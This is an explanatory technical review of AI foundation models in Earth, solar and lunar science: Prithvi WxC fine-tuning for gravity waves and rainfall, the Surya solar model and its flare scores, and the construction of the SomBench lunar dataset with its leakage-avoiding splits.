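Air that flows over a mountain range or rises in a thunderstorm sets off gravity waves, ripples that carry momentum upward and can speed up or slow down the winds high above. Many are too small for a climate model's grid to capture, so modellers approximate their effect with a formula called a parameterization. Most of these formulas treat each column of air separately, although real waves also travel sideways.

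Gupta, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning AI Foundation Models to Develop Subgrid-Scale Parameterizations*, trained a replacement with Prithvi WxC, expanding a test from the original paper. They calculated the waves' momentum flux from ERA5:

*F* = (1/*g*) × (*u*′*ω*′, *v*′*ω*′)

Here *u*′ and *v*′ are the small-scale parts of the eastward and northward wind, *ω*′ is the departure of the vertical motion from its average around the latitude circle, and *g* is gravitational acceleration. Gupta and colleagues then averaged the fluxes onto a grid of about 280 kilometres, so coarse that a climate model using it would produce almost no waves. They froze Prithvi WxC, set its lead time to zero, and trained four new layers on each side of the frozen model to predict the flux from wind, temperature and pressure.

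The baseline was an Attention U-Net, a U-Net that learns which details to carry across, with 35 million weights. Gupta and colleagues compared the spread of predicted fluxes, *p*, with the spread in ERA5, *q*, using the Hellinger distance:

*H* = 1 − ∫ √(*p*(*x*) *q*(*x*)) d*x*

The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On daily values, Prithvi WxC scored 0.062 and the U-Net 0.116. Over the Drake Passage, south of Cape Horn, the correlation with ERA5 over time was 0.99 for Prithvi WxC and 0.84 for the U-Net. Over the tropical Pacific, the hardest of six regions, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.76. The largest gains came in the upper stratosphere, above the highest level in the pretraining data.

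On monthly averages the two models were nearly tied, at 0.003 and 0.005. The U-Net was slightly better in the lower stratosphere over Newfoundland and in the lowest layer of the atmosphere over the Southern Ocean. Both models predicted zero too often when the true flux was small.

The test set was a single month, May 2015, and the training set included the months on either side. ERA5 is also an imperfect reference, because its waves come from the underlying weather model and it misses those shorter than about 150 to 200 kilometres. Fine-tuning took 208 processor-hours (26 hours on eight processors), compared with 110 for the U-Net, although the fine-tuned model passed the U-Net's accuracy 40% of the way through. When the paper appeared, Gupta and colleagues were still connecting their network to a climate model, so they could not yet show that it improves a climate simulation.

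Neither the downscaling test nor the wave test included a control model that started from random weights. Both tests show that a frozen Prithvi WxC can serve as the core of a useful model, but they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining.

### Rainfall and the current competition

The newest follow-up, *Prithvi-Precip* (Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned two sizes of Prithvi WxC to forecast rainfall, which the original model did not predict. The version with 280 million weights beat the full-size model at every lead time. Training the full-size model took so much compute that the team could use only four rollout steps instead of six, and they think it remained undertrained.

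They also found a weakness in training on a reanalysis. Observations do not directly constrain the rainfall in MERRA-2, so they trained one copy of the model on MERRA-2 rain and another on IMERG, a NASA product that estimates rain from satellites. Each copy scored best against the kind of data it was trained on. Against independent radar measurements in the United States, the IMERG copy was better at all lead times. Testing on later years of the same archive, as most of the original Prithvi WxC tests did, would not have revealed this weakness.

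Pfreundschuh and colleagues then added raw satellite observations to the reanalysis input, which improved forecasts for about the first 40 hours. In tests covering March to August 2025, the resulting model clearly outperformed GEOS-FP, NASA's physics-based forecast, which uses the same weather model as MERRA-2. The results were closer against AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. Prithvi-Precip was more accurate than AIFS for about 40 hours when measured against IMERG, but it had also been trained on IMERG. When measured against American radar, its lead was minimal and lasted only 18 hours. Against Brazilian rain gauges, it was slightly ahead at 6 and 12 hours. AIFS was better at long range in all three comparisons, possibly because it starts from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere.

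Members of the original team co-wrote both the wave and the rainfall studies, so neither is independent. Other projects have used the model as a component. *Precipitation Downscaling Using Foundation Model-Conditioned Diffusion* (2026) uses the model's frozen encoder to guide an image-generating network that sharpens rainfall maps, and *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) tests ways of adapting the model and Aurora, a rival foundation model, by training fewer parameters.

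For forecasts several days ahead, the specialised models are the better choice. ECMWF already runs AIFS alongside its physics-based system, according to *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025). GenCast produces a range of possible outcomes, while Prithvi WxC produces one. Prithvi WxC is more useful as a starting point for tasks those models were not built for.

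### When to reconstruct and when to forecast

Reconstruction suits tasks with incomplete inputs or whose output describes the same moment as the input, while forecasting suits tasks that predict a later state. Like the atmosphere, the Sun changes within hours, so forecasting was a natural choice for the next model in the series. The Moon's surface changes too little for forecasting to be useful. Combining the two objectives made Prithvi WxC a flexible base model, but it still needed a second phase of training on forecasting alone, and NASA and IBM released two sets of weights.

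A model trained only to fill gaps in weather data does not learn to predict how weather changes over time. The simplest check is to compare its forecast with an unchanged copy of the current weather map, which is hard to beat an hour ahead and easy to beat after three days. A model trained only to forecast returns coarse or incomplete data almost unchanged instead of filling in the missing detail.

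Forecast errors also depend on how the model is trained to forecast. Pfreundschuh and colleagues compared rollout in six-hour steps with a version that jumped directly to any lead time up to 96 hours. Rollout was more accurate at every lead time, except in its bias. It was trained only up to 36 hours ahead, and beyond that it increasingly predicted too little rain. The direct version predicted too much rain at short lead times, and in early trials its forecasts beyond 48 hours began to overfit while the shorter ones were still improving. An average over all lead times would hide these faults, so the error has to be plotted at each lead time.

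Average error can also hide smoothing, because squared error favours a blurred forecast between two possible storm paths over a sharp forecast of either one, as it favoured blended patches in the Earth model. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compared six AI models with three physics-based systems at 10 to 15 days. The AI models scored better on several standard measures, but they generally predicted fewer of the extreme heat episodes than IFS did, largely because many of them produced maps too smooth to show peak temperatures.

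## Pretraining on images of the Sun

Surya, named after the Sanskrit word for the Sun, has 366 million weights and learns only by forecasting. It takes two sets of solar images recorded an hour apart and predicts the set for an hour later. It is mainly meant to forecast space weather, the bursts of radiation and charged particles from the Sun that can disrupt radio, satellite navigation and power grids. Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025) report in *Surya* that it beat older, simpler networks on all four tasks they tested. They did not train the same model from random weights for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that lead comes from pretraining.

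### The Solar Dynamics Observatory archive

The Solar Dynamics Observatory is a NASA satellite that has observed the Sun since 2010 and produces about 1.5 terabytes of data a day. Surya uses data from two of the satellite's instruments. The Atmospheric Imaging Assembly (AIA) photographs the Sun's atmosphere in ultraviolet light, and Surya uses eight of its channels, which show gas at different temperatures. The Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager (HMI) measures the surface and supplies five more channels: the magnetic field along the line of sight, the field's three components, and the speed at which gas moves towards or away from the satellite. Each of the 13 channels is 4,096 by 4,096 pixels.

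*SuryaBench* (Roy, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes the prepared archive, which has one set of layers every 12 minutes from May 2010 to December 2024. The Surya paper gives the archive's size as 257 terabytes, while *SuryaBench* gives it as about 360.

Pretraining used only images from 2011 to 2019. The team reserved 15 to 31 January of each year for testing and discarded the two weeks on either side. The Sun rotates about once every 27 days, which brings the same active regions (areas with strong magnetic fields where flares start) back into view. Without the gaps, a test image could show nearly the same Sun as a training image.

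### Aligning and calibrating the images

A raw AIA image and an HMI map from the same moment do not line up, because their scales differ, the Sun is off-centre, and one of the two may be upside down. The team rotated every AIA image so that solar north was at the top, centred the Sun, and set the scale to 0.6 arcseconds per pixel (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). They resampled the slightly finer HMI maps onto the same grid. The Sun also looks larger when the Earth is closer to it, so they fixed its radius at 976 arcseconds in every image.

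The team also corrected the images' brightness, because AIA exposures last between 0.05 and 2.9 seconds and its sensors have lost sensitivity over the years. The current solar cycle is more active than the last one, but it does not look more active in the uncorrected images. The team adjusted for exposure time, multiplied the values by the instrument team's published correction factors, and capped the results at 16,383, the highest value the detector can record.

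For each HMI map, the researchers looked for AIA images from the same moment. If any channel had a quality warning, they looked for images up to two minutes away, and if that failed, they dropped that time from the dataset.

The last step compresses the range of values, because a few flare pixels are far brighter than the rest of the Sun and would dominate training:

*x*′ = [sign(*x*) × ln(1 + |*x*| / 100) − *μ*] / *σ*

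Here *μ* and *σ* are the channel's mean and standard deviation after the logarithm. HMI's magnetic maps have a noise level of about 15 gauss and a maximum of about 4,500, so without the division by 100, noise would fill a third of the scale (ln 16 / ln 4,501 = 0.33) instead of about 4%.

### Fitting full-size images into memory

One training input contains 2 × 13 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or 1.7 gigabytes. Earlier foundation models for the Sun used smaller inputs, with images shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels, a 64th of the original number. Roy and colleagues kept the full resolution and cut the images into patches 16 pixels wide. This gives 65,536 tokens, and comparing every token with every other would require 4.3 billion comparisons in each block.

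Eight of the network's ten main blocks use long-short attention, a method that takes less computation. These blocks compare each token in detail only with its close neighbours. For the rest of the Sun, they condense all the tokens into a short list of weighted averages and compare each token with that list. SpaceML's *Getting Started*, a guide to fine-tuning Surya, gives the list's length as four.

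The other two blocks, which hold nearly half of Surya's weights, use spectral gating instead of comparing tokens. They use a Fourier transform to split the grid of tokens into waves of different widths, multiply each wave by a learned weight, and transform the result back. This can strengthen broad patterns and suppress noise. In a short trial, a version with attention in place of these two blocks had the same error, so their only measurable benefit was using 6% less memory.

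### Learning to predict the next hour

Surya was trained to minimize mean squared error, as the Earth models were, but its error was calculated over every pixel of all 13 layers, predicted an hour ahead. The first phase took 160,000 steps on 128 processors. The second phase used rollouts, as Prithvi WxC's training did, and extended them to five hours.

The table compares Surya's error with the errors of two simple forecasts. One is an unchanged copy of the latest image. The other comes from a network with only 642 weights, which learns how far to shift each pixel and so captures little more than the Sun's rotation.

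| Hours ahead | Unchanged image | Rotation only | Surya before rollouts | Surya after rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.342 | 0.201 | 0.202 |
| 6 | 0.944 | 0.597 | 0.294 | 0.270 |
| 12 | 1.168 | 0.800 | 0.385 | 0.317 |

The Sun's rotation alone accounts for 43% of the error that comes from assuming the image stays unchanged for an hour, so a model that predicts only rotation is the fairer baseline. Surya still beats it easily. The team also tried having the large network predict only what the rotation model missed, but that worked less well than predicting the whole image.

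Some of Surya's lead probably comes from blurring, which squared error rewards here as it did in the Earth and weather models. Surya loses the finest detail in the magnetic maps and in one of the sharpest AIA channels, though the smoothing also reduces noise in two noisy channels. Roy and colleagues tried a version that produces a range of possible outcomes. It kept more detail but sometimes added patch-sized errors. Surya gives a single forecast, while *Machine Learning Applications in the Solar Interior and Atmosphere* (2026), a review, lists forecasts that include their own uncertainty as one condition for the long-term value of such models.

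Another drawback of pretraining on forecasting, Roy and colleagues argue, is that each token comes to describe mainly its own patch of the Sun, while a flare warning depends on patterns across many patches. With its weights frozen, Surya quickly reached reasonable flare scores and then stopped improving. The best results came from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

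### Active regions, solar wind and ultraviolet output

The main baselines were AlexNet and ResNet50, standard image networks from 2012 and 2016. The table shows the better baseline for each task.

| Task | Measure | Surya | Best trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining active regions | IoU (higher is better) | 0.768 | 0.688 (U-Net) |
| Solar wind speed, four days ahead | Typical error, km/s | 75.9 | 93.8 (ResNet50) |
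| Ultraviolet spectrum, 1,343 bands | Average error, % | 1.48 | 1.68 (AlexNet) |

The active-region score is a poor measure of agreement with human experts, because a fixed procedure drew the outlines. The procedure found places in the HMI line-of-sight maps where strong magnetic fields of opposite direction lie close together. Those maps are also among Surya's inputs, so the networks were learning to reproduce the output of a short program.

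Surya predicts solar wind speed more accurately than repeating the speed from 27 days earlier, which gives an error of 89 km/s. Published methods that also use recent wind measurements do better than Surya, with errors of 61 to 71 km/s, though they were tested over different periods. Roy and colleagues call that comparison unfair because Surya uses only images, but it is the one that matters to forecasters, who would have those measurements.

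In the ultraviolet test, Surya's average error was about the same as that of FISM, the model in operational use, at 1.5%. Surya needs data from fewer instruments, and its squared error was less than half of FISM's, which suggests that it handles large flares better. But AlexNet's squared error was only 4% higher than Surya's, so most of the reduction in squared error did not require a foundation model.

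### Scoring flare forecasts

In the flare test, a model predicts whether a strong flare will occur in the next 24 hours. A strong flare is one of class M or X, meaning its peak X-ray intensity is at least 10⁻⁵ watts per square metre.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this. Suppose strong flares occur on 10 days in 1,000. A program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate and useless. Forecasters therefore prefer the True Skill Statistic (TSS), which is the share of flares caught minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm:

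TSS = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) − *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*)

*TP* is the number of flares correctly predicted, *FN* the number of flares missed, *FP* the number of false alarms and *TN* the number of quiet periods correctly predicted. A forecaster that always predicts no flare scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

TSS can mislead as well. A program that catches 8 of the 10 flares and raises false alarms on 99 of the 990 quiet days scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which looks good, although only 8 of its 107 warnings are right. The Heidke Skill Score (HSS) compares the forecasts with random guessing and penalises those false alarms more heavily:

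HSS = 2(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / [(*TP* + *FN*)(*FN* + *TN*) + (*TP* + *FP*)(*FP* + *TN*)]

The same program gets an HSS of only 0.12. *JW-FD_V2* (2026), a paper on a flare dataset, points out that ROC-AUC, another common score, measures only whether flaring cases rank above quiet ones. A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee useful yes-or-no warnings.

Roy and colleagues report TSS, HSS and F1. The lower half of the table gives the approximate underlying counts per 1,000 forecasts, which can be calculated from the three scores together.

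| | Surya | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| TSS | 0.436 | 0.358 |
| HSS | 0.522 | 0.398 |
| F1 | 0.561 | 0.454 |
| Flares caught, out of about 107 | 49 | 43 |
| False alarms | 18 | 40 |
| Plain accuracy | 92% | 90% |

Surya's advantage comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms. It catches only slightly more flares than AlexNet and still misses more than half. A model that always answered "no" would have been 89% accurate on this test. Roy and colleagues describe the flare models as a proof of concept, not optimised for operational use.

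The other baseline, ResNet50, had a TSS of 0.018, barely better than chance. The same type of network scored 0.261 in the SuryaBench paper, so the version in the Surya paper was probably badly trained or set up differently. AlexNet's TSS was almost identical in both papers, which makes it the safer comparison.

### Where the 16% comes from

NASA's announcements combine two separate results. Leese wrote that Surya can predict flares two hours ahead "with an accuracy 16% above the benchmark". In IBM's press release, carried by AAP, the 16% refers to yes-or-no classification, and the two-hour forecast is a different task. In Engadget's *IBM and NASA made an open-source AI model for predicting solar weather*, Bernabé-Moreno applies the figure to predicting whether a flare will occur in the next 24 hours.

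The exact metric and baseline behind the 16% figure are unclear. IBM Research calls it an improvement in "solar flare classification accuracy" but names no baseline. The figure does not match the published results, in which Surya's gain over AlexNet is 22% in TSS, 31% in HSS and 24% in F1, and the counts above imply a gain of about 3% in plain accuracy. SpaceML's guide lists the 22% gain. IBM attributes the 16% to early testing, so it may come from a version that the paper does not describe.

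Roy and colleagues give no skill score for the two-hour result. They ran the pretrained model on data from shortly before known flares, including ones on 7 January 2014 and 13 January 2015, and the flares appeared in the images it produced. For the 2015 flare, the total predicted brightness closely followed the observations in every AIA channel but one. Neither date was in the training data. But because all these examples start from flares that did occur, they cannot show how often Surya would predict a flare that never comes.

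### Tests since the release

There is still little independent evidence on Surya. The most detailed later test, *Cross-Modal Solar Image Synthesis* (Marena, Muñoz Jaramillo and colleagues, 2026), is only partly independent, since Andrés Muñoz-Jaramillo also led Surya's science team. It used LoRA to adapt Surya to a task far from its pretraining, predicting AIA images from a single ground-based image taken in infrared light that helium absorbs. Such images go back further than AIA's, so accurate predictions could show what the Sun's upper atmosphere looked like before 2010.

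With 679 training images, the predictions had correlations of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.84 with the true images in three AIA channels. They reproduced the broad structure of the Sun but tended to lose small bright cores. A fourth version outlined coronal holes, dark regions that send out fast solar wind, with an IoU of only 0.44. These scores may be too high because the test images came from the Decembers of 2012 to 2014, which were in Surya's pretraining data. A check on three dates before the satellite's launch, which avoids this problem, gave a correlation of 0.65 with images from an older spacecraft, or 0.71 after an extra network sharpened the predictions. Marena and colleagues also did not train a model from a random start for comparison, and say they cannot tell how much pretraining contributed.

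*CORONA-Fields* (2025) made that comparison, but for a different solar model, SDO-FM. Pretraining made learning faster and more stable on a solar wind task, although overall performance was limited.

*Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* (2025) tested general-purpose image and video models on HMI magnetic maps and reported a TSS of about 0.60 to 0.65. Surya scored 0.436, but these results don't show which is better, because the tests used different data and different ways of balancing flares against quiet periods.

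### Releasing a benchmark with the model

SuryaBench is meant to make such comparisons possible. Evaluations of the Earth models had relied largely on test sets that other groups had assembled. For the Sun, the team released the prepared images and six labelled tasks alongside the model. The lunar project likewise released a benchmark, SomBench, with its model. SuryaBench's tasks are the four described above, plus predicting where active regions will emerge and reconstructing the magnetic field above the surface. Their datasets range from 50 emerging active regions to 189,397 ultraviolet spectra.

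The benchmark's flare task has 128,352 hourly labels in two versions. One records the strongest flare in the next 24 hours. The other adds up all flares of class C and above, weighting each flare's number by 1 for class C, 10 for M and 100 for X. A day with flares of C2.2, M3.5, C7.7 and C5.3 scores 2.2 + 35 + 7.7 + 5.3 = 50.2, and any score above 10 counts as a "yes".

The benchmark also provides baseline scores, which can be a useful check on large models. An LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, predicted how active regions emerge with less than a tenth of a transformer's squared error.

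The two papers, however, split the data differently. SuryaBench uses images from 2010 to 2018 for training, 2019 for validation and 2020 for testing, while Surya's pretraining included most of 2019. The Sun was near the minimum of its cycle in 2019 and 2020, when strong flares are scarce, yet the SuryaBench paper recommends sampling the whole cycle. Anyone who publishes a score therefore has to state which split they used.

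The other obstacle is the size of the data. Training and testing on the flare task takes about 70 terabytes of images, according to *Surya Flare Forecasting Models*, the download page for the fine-tuned flare versions. SpaceML's guide includes a template for starting smaller, which reads the images from cloud storage and can limit a trial run to ten examples.

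## Building the training data for the Moon

The earlier models began with fairly uniform data. The Earth models used an archive that NASA had already merged, the weather model used a single global grid, and Surya used two instruments on one satellite. For the Moon, Patil and colleagues built SomBench by aligning measurements from ten instruments on four missions, because no ready-made archive was as broad. Its tiles cover the Moon many times over at 100 metres per pixel, but less than 1% of it at 1 metre per pixel.

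### Why lunar measurements are hard to combine

The sharpest images in SomBench have pixels about 1 metre wide, while the gravity map has pixels 20 kilometres wide, so one gravity pixel covers as much ground as about 400 million image pixels. The Earth models could stack their six bands because every band had the same grid, but the lunar data can't be stacked this way.

The maps also use different projections, the mathematical rules for drawing a sphere on a flat surface. Many lunar maps use one projection for the middle latitudes and another for the poles, so the same crater can have a different shape and position in two files. Even the definition of latitude and longitude can vary. McClernan and Dennis, in *Lunar Grid Systems, Coordinate Systems, and Map Projections for the Artemis Missions*, describe two standard reference frames, one aligned with the axes of the Moon's body and the other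 with the average direction to Earth. The same coordinates in the two frames can refer to points up to about 875 metres apart.

Most of the maps have gaps. Kaguya's main mineral maps stop at 55° north and south, several maps related to ice cover only areas near the poles, and an average tile at 100 metres per pixel is missing about 41% of its radar pixels.

Lighting causes a different kind of trouble, because it changes how the ground looks even when the ground stays the same. IBM Research points out that the Moon has two weeks of sunlight followed by two weeks of darkness, and almost no atmosphere to scatter light into the shadows. The height of the Sun is usually given as the incidence angle, which is 0° when the Sun is overhead and 90° when it is on the horizon. On level ground, the length of a shadow is

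shadow length = height × tan(incidence angle)

Patil and colleagues warn that the Sun's height and direction dominate the contrast in lunar images, and that a model can end up learning the lighting instead of the geology. A crater rim 100 metres high casts a 58-metre shadow at an incidence angle of 30° and a 567-metre shadow at 80°. Long shadows are normal near the poles, where the Sun is always low.

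### The missions and instruments

| Mission | Instrument | What it contributes | Pixel size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (NASA, since 2009) | Narrow-angle camera (NAC) | Greyscale images, and elevation from pairs of images | About 1 m (elevation 3 m) |
| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter | Wide-angle camera (WAC) | Images in five visible and two ultraviolet bands, and titanium | 100–500 m |
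| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter | LOLA, a laser altimeter | Elevation, roughness, and sunlight and shadow at the poles | 20 m–1 km |
| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter | Diviner, a heat sensor | Temperature, rocks, and the depth at which ice could survive | 240 m–15 km |
| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter | Mini-RF, a radar | Radar reflections, which depend on roughness and material | 90 m |
| Kaguya (Japan, 2007–2009) | Terrain Camera | Elevation from pairs of images | 60 m |
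| Kaguya | Multi-band Imager | Eight visible and near-infrared bands, and minerals | 60 m–1 km |
| Kaguya | Spectral Profiler | Minerals near the poles | 1 km |
| GRAIL (NASA, 2011–2012) | Twin spacecraft that tracked each other | Gravity | 20 km |
| Lunar Prospector (NASA, 1998–1999) | Neutron spectrometer | Hydrogen in the top tens of centimetres of soil | 15 km |

The instruments partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Cameras record little or nothing inside a crater that never gets sunlight, but the laser altimeter supplies its own light and the neutron spectrometer needs none. The neutron spectrometer is used to map hydrogen, which can be a sign of water, but the map is too coarse to pick out a single small crater. High values in one of the radar maps can come from either ice or rough, blocky ground, so Patil and colleagues advise against using that map alone to find ice.

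Patil and colleagues count ten instruments, while IBM's announcement gives nine, possibly because it counts the narrow-angle and wide-angle cameras as one. CP24's *IBM, NASA launch AI model to help map ice, craters on Moon* (2026) and the same report on CTV News wrongly attribute the data to "four NASA missions", although Kaguya was Japanese.

An earlier version of the project relied on one mission, the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. *Soma foundation model for multi modal lunar science using LRO datasets* (Zadrozny and Wittmann, 2025) presented a model built on data from the orbiter, which, according to the paper, had gathered more data in 16 years than all previous planetary missions combined. SomBench still takes all its camera images from that orbiter, and the other three missions contribute finished maps.

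### Choosing and calibrating the camera images

The two narrow-angle cameras have taken almost three million images, and the wide-angle camera more than 1.2 million. Patil and colleagues removed night images and any with quality warnings. They grouped the rest by latitude, longitude, and the Sun's height and direction, then dropped groups with fewer than 50 images. They drew 4,000 images for each camera from the remaining groups, in proportion to each group's size, which keeps the mix of places and lighting close to the archive's. The first Earth model's team had instead drawn equally from each group.

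The researchers then supplemented the original sample with images of features that interest scientists, such as bright swirls, cliffs and old volcanic deposits. These additions make up 52,110 of the 63,468 images selected from the wide-angle camera. The selection therefore favours ground that scientists had already marked as interesting.

Raw images need several corrections before they can be compared. The team used ISIS, a standard software package for planetary images, to attach the camera's position and direction to each file, correct for the sensor's uneven response, and reduce a known echo in which part of the signal repeats in other columns of the detector.

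### Projecting the images onto the terrain

Even after calibration, an image shows the terrain from a single viewpoint, which can make high ground appear out of place. If the camera looks 10° away from vertical, the top of a 1,000-metre mountain appears about 176 metres from its true map position (1,000 × tan 10°). To remove these shifts, the team used the Ames Stereo Pipeline, a program that traces each pixel along the camera's line of sight to a model of the terrain.

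For latitudes up to 60°, that terrain model combines 4.5 billion laser height measurements from LOLA with 43,200 elevation maps from Kaguya's Terrain Camera. Its typical vertical error is 3 to 4 metres. It supplies three of SomBench's layers: elevation, slope, and aspect, which is the compass direction a slope faces. Because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers, Patil and colleagues store the sine and cosine of aspect, which hardly differ between the two.

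Each projected image goes into one of 90 map zones or two polar caps. McClernan and Dennis define the zones, which are strips of longitude 8° wide, cut in two at the equator. A narrow strip can lie flat with little distortion, whereas a map of the whole Moon cannot. The zone number for a longitude *λ*, counted from −180° to 180°, is

zone = ⌊(*λ* + 180) / 8⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. The Apollo 11 landing site is at about 23° east, just north of the equator. (23 + 180) / 8 is 25.4, which rounds down to 25, so the site is in zone 26N.

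The projection used for the strips preserves angles and slightly distorts areas, although Fraccaro and colleagues call these projections equal-area. At the edge of a zone near the equator, distances are off by just over 0.1%, or about 50 metres over 51.2 kilometres. That is half a WAC pixel, so it makes little difference to training.

### Following one tile

A program cuts each WAC image into tiles by moving a window of 512 by 512 pixels across it. At 100 metres per pixel, the window covers a square 51.2 kilometres on a side. If the visible image, the ultraviolet image and the elevation map are all complete within the window, the program keeps the tile and moves 512 pixels so that the next tile doesn't overlap. Otherwise it moves only 120 pixels, because complete data may start a short distance away.

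The program also checks whether the tile lies within one zone. The landing site is close to the equator, which separates zones 26N and 26S, so the program drops a window that extends south across the equator but accepts one slightly farther north.

Next, the program cuts the same square out of every other map. Few pixel sizes divide exactly into 51.2 kilometres, so it changes each one slightly:

*N* = round(*L* / *r*)

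new pixel size = *L* / *N*

Here *L* is the width of the tile, *r* is the original pixel size and *N* is the number of pixels along one side. For elevation, 51,200 / 60 = 853.3, so the tile gets 853 pixels on a side, each 60.02 metres wide. For gravity, 51,200 / 20,000 = 2.56, so the tile gets three pixels on a side, each 17.1 kilometres wide. All the layers then have exactly the same corners, despite their different numbers of pixels. The smaller gravity pixels contain no extra detail, because the program only interpolates between the original values.

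The table compares this tile with one from a NAC image, which is also 512 pixels wide but covers only 512 metres.

| Layer | Original pixel size | Pixels in a WAC tile | Pixels in a NAC tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 100 m or 1 m | 512 × 512 | 512 × 512 |
| Elevation from NAC image pairs | 3 m | not included | 171 × 171 |
| Elevation from LOLA and Kaguya | 60 m | 853 × 853 | 9 × 9 |
| Rock abundance | 240 m | 213 × 213 | 2 × 2 |
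| Roughness | 1 km | 51 × 51 | 1 × 1 |
| Temperature | 15 km | 3 × 3 | 1 × 1 |
| Gravity | 20 km | 3 × 3 | 1 × 1 |

Interpolation works for measurements but not for categories. SomBench includes a geological map that divides the Moon into 43 numbered kinds of ground. Interpolating halfway between a pixel of type 10 and one of type 20 would produce type 15, which might be an unrelated kind of ground. For this map, the program copies the value of the nearest pixel instead.

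#### Recording the gaps

If a map has no measurement for part of the tile, the program marks those pixels as missing rather than filling them in, because a model could learn from invented values that look like measurements. If more than 90% of a layer's pixels are missing, the program leaves the layer out and records its absence in a catalogue. A layer made of several bands counts as absent if any band is absent. The catalogue also lists the share of missing pixels in each layer, so users can set their own limit.

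Near the poles, where complete images are rare, the program accepts a window if its camera image has any valid pixels. The stricter rule used elsewhere would exclude almost every polar window. The program limits the looser rule to the poles because it would otherwise fill the dataset with mostly empty tiles.

#### Storing the Sun and camera angles

The program copies the original image's viewing conditions into the tile's catalogue entry, including the incidence angle, the direction of the sunlight, the camera's angle from vertical, and the angle between the Sun and the camera as seen from the ground. The lunar model later receives these values as part of its input. Fraccaro and colleagues note that the values don't reveal any answers to the model, because they are available for any image someone might want to analyse.

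The program also uses the Sun's position to match temperature data to each image. Diviner's maps show the Moon at 24 points in its day, about 30 hours apart. The program includes all 24 and adds a copy of the one closest to the time of the image. Near the poles, separate sets for summer and winter bring the total to 48 maps plus the copy.

The Apollo 11 tile has about 1.3 million values from the visible image and nine from the gravity map. If another WAC image shows the same plain with the Sun lower, the program makes another tile with longer shadows and nearly identical maps of everything else.

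### Two sets of tiles

The program repeated this process for two sets of images, which Patil and colleagues call tracks.

| | WAC track | NAC track |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 963,609 | 1,000,113 |
| Width of a tile | 51.2 km | 512 m |
| Images used | 54,080 pairs (visible and ultraviolet) | 1,107 |
| Average tiles per image | 18 | 903 |

The WAC and NAC sets have similar numbers of tiles but cover very different amounts of ground. The WAC tiles total about 67 times the Moon's surface area, so an average spot appears in dozens of tiles. The NAC tiles would cover at most 0.7% of the surface even without overlap, and many of them overlap.

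The NAC track is small because Patil and colleagues prioritised alignment over coverage. They had selected 11,302 NAC images for all of SomBench, but ordinary NAC images can be misplaced by tens of metres, or tens of pixels at this scale. For the tiles, they used only images that other researchers had already aligned with one another and with detailed elevation maps. Of these, 675 came from ten sites that the orbiter photographed repeatedly under different lighting, including 99 of the Apollo 11 site. The other 432 came from places where pairs of NAC images had been turned into elevation maps. They therefore did not use the evenly drawn sample of 4,000 NAC images for the metre-scale tiles.

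Repeated images of the same sites under many lighting conditions can help a model learn to distinguish features of the ground from effects of the light. Ten sites are a narrow basis for learning what the rest of the Moon looks like, though the places with elevation maps add some variety.

### Keeping the test ground out of training

Patil and colleagues pretrain the model on the training tiles, use the validation tiles to help choose its best version, and reserve the test tiles for evaluation and fine-tuning. Datasets are usually split at random, with about 80% of the examples for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

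With SomBench, a random split would put near-duplicates of the test tiles into the training set. Suppose *m* tiles show the same piece of ground and one of them lands in the test set. If each of the others has an 80% chance of going into training, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.2^(*m* − 1)

The chance that a test image shows ground also in the training data is 96% for ground that appears three times and 99.8% for ground that appears five times. A model tested this way could score well by memorizing places in its training data, so the score would be a poor measure of how it handles new terrain.

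Patil and colleagues instead assign whole zones. If zone 26N is a training zone, every tile that shows the Apollo 11 site goes into training, regardless of source image or lighting. The program therefore had to drop tiles that cross a border. Each polar cap is too large and important to go into a single set, so the team divided the caps into separate areas, again ensuring that overlapping tiles stay together. Both tracks use the same division, so no model is trained on a place at 1 metre per pixel and then tested on it at 100.

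Because each zone was assigned whole to one set, the splits only approximate the target percentages. The WAC tiles came out at 78.3% training, 12.0% validation and 9.7% test, and the NAC tiles at 75.1%, 15.7% and 9.2%. The NAC split is probably further from the target because all the tiles from a heavily photographed site go into the same set.

This method prevents the same ground from appearing in both the training and test sets, but neighbouring zones can still be related. A lava plain, for example, may continue across the border between a training zone and a test zone. A distant region with different geology would be a harder test. Anyone who makes a new split also has to keep the zones intact, or the same ground will appear in both sets again.

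### What the tiles leave out

Only 6,871 of the WAC tiles (0.7%) and about 6,070 of the NAC tiles (0.6%) have polar layers such as permanent shadow, average sunlight and hydrogen. This is partly because the ground beyond 80° latitude makes up only about 1.5% of the Moon. The tiles also depend on camera images, and good ones are rare near the poles. Searching for polar ice is one of NASA's main uses for the model, but more than 99% of its pretraining tiles come from elsewhere on the Moon.

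The zones may create another gap. They narrow from 243 kilometres wide at the equator to 42 kilometres at 80° latitude, according to McClernan and Dennis. Beyond about 78°, they are too narrow to hold a WAC tile, which is 51.2 kilometres wide. The rule against crossing borders should therefore remove nearly all WAC tiles in the narrow ring between that latitude and the polar cap. NAC tiles are small enough to fit.

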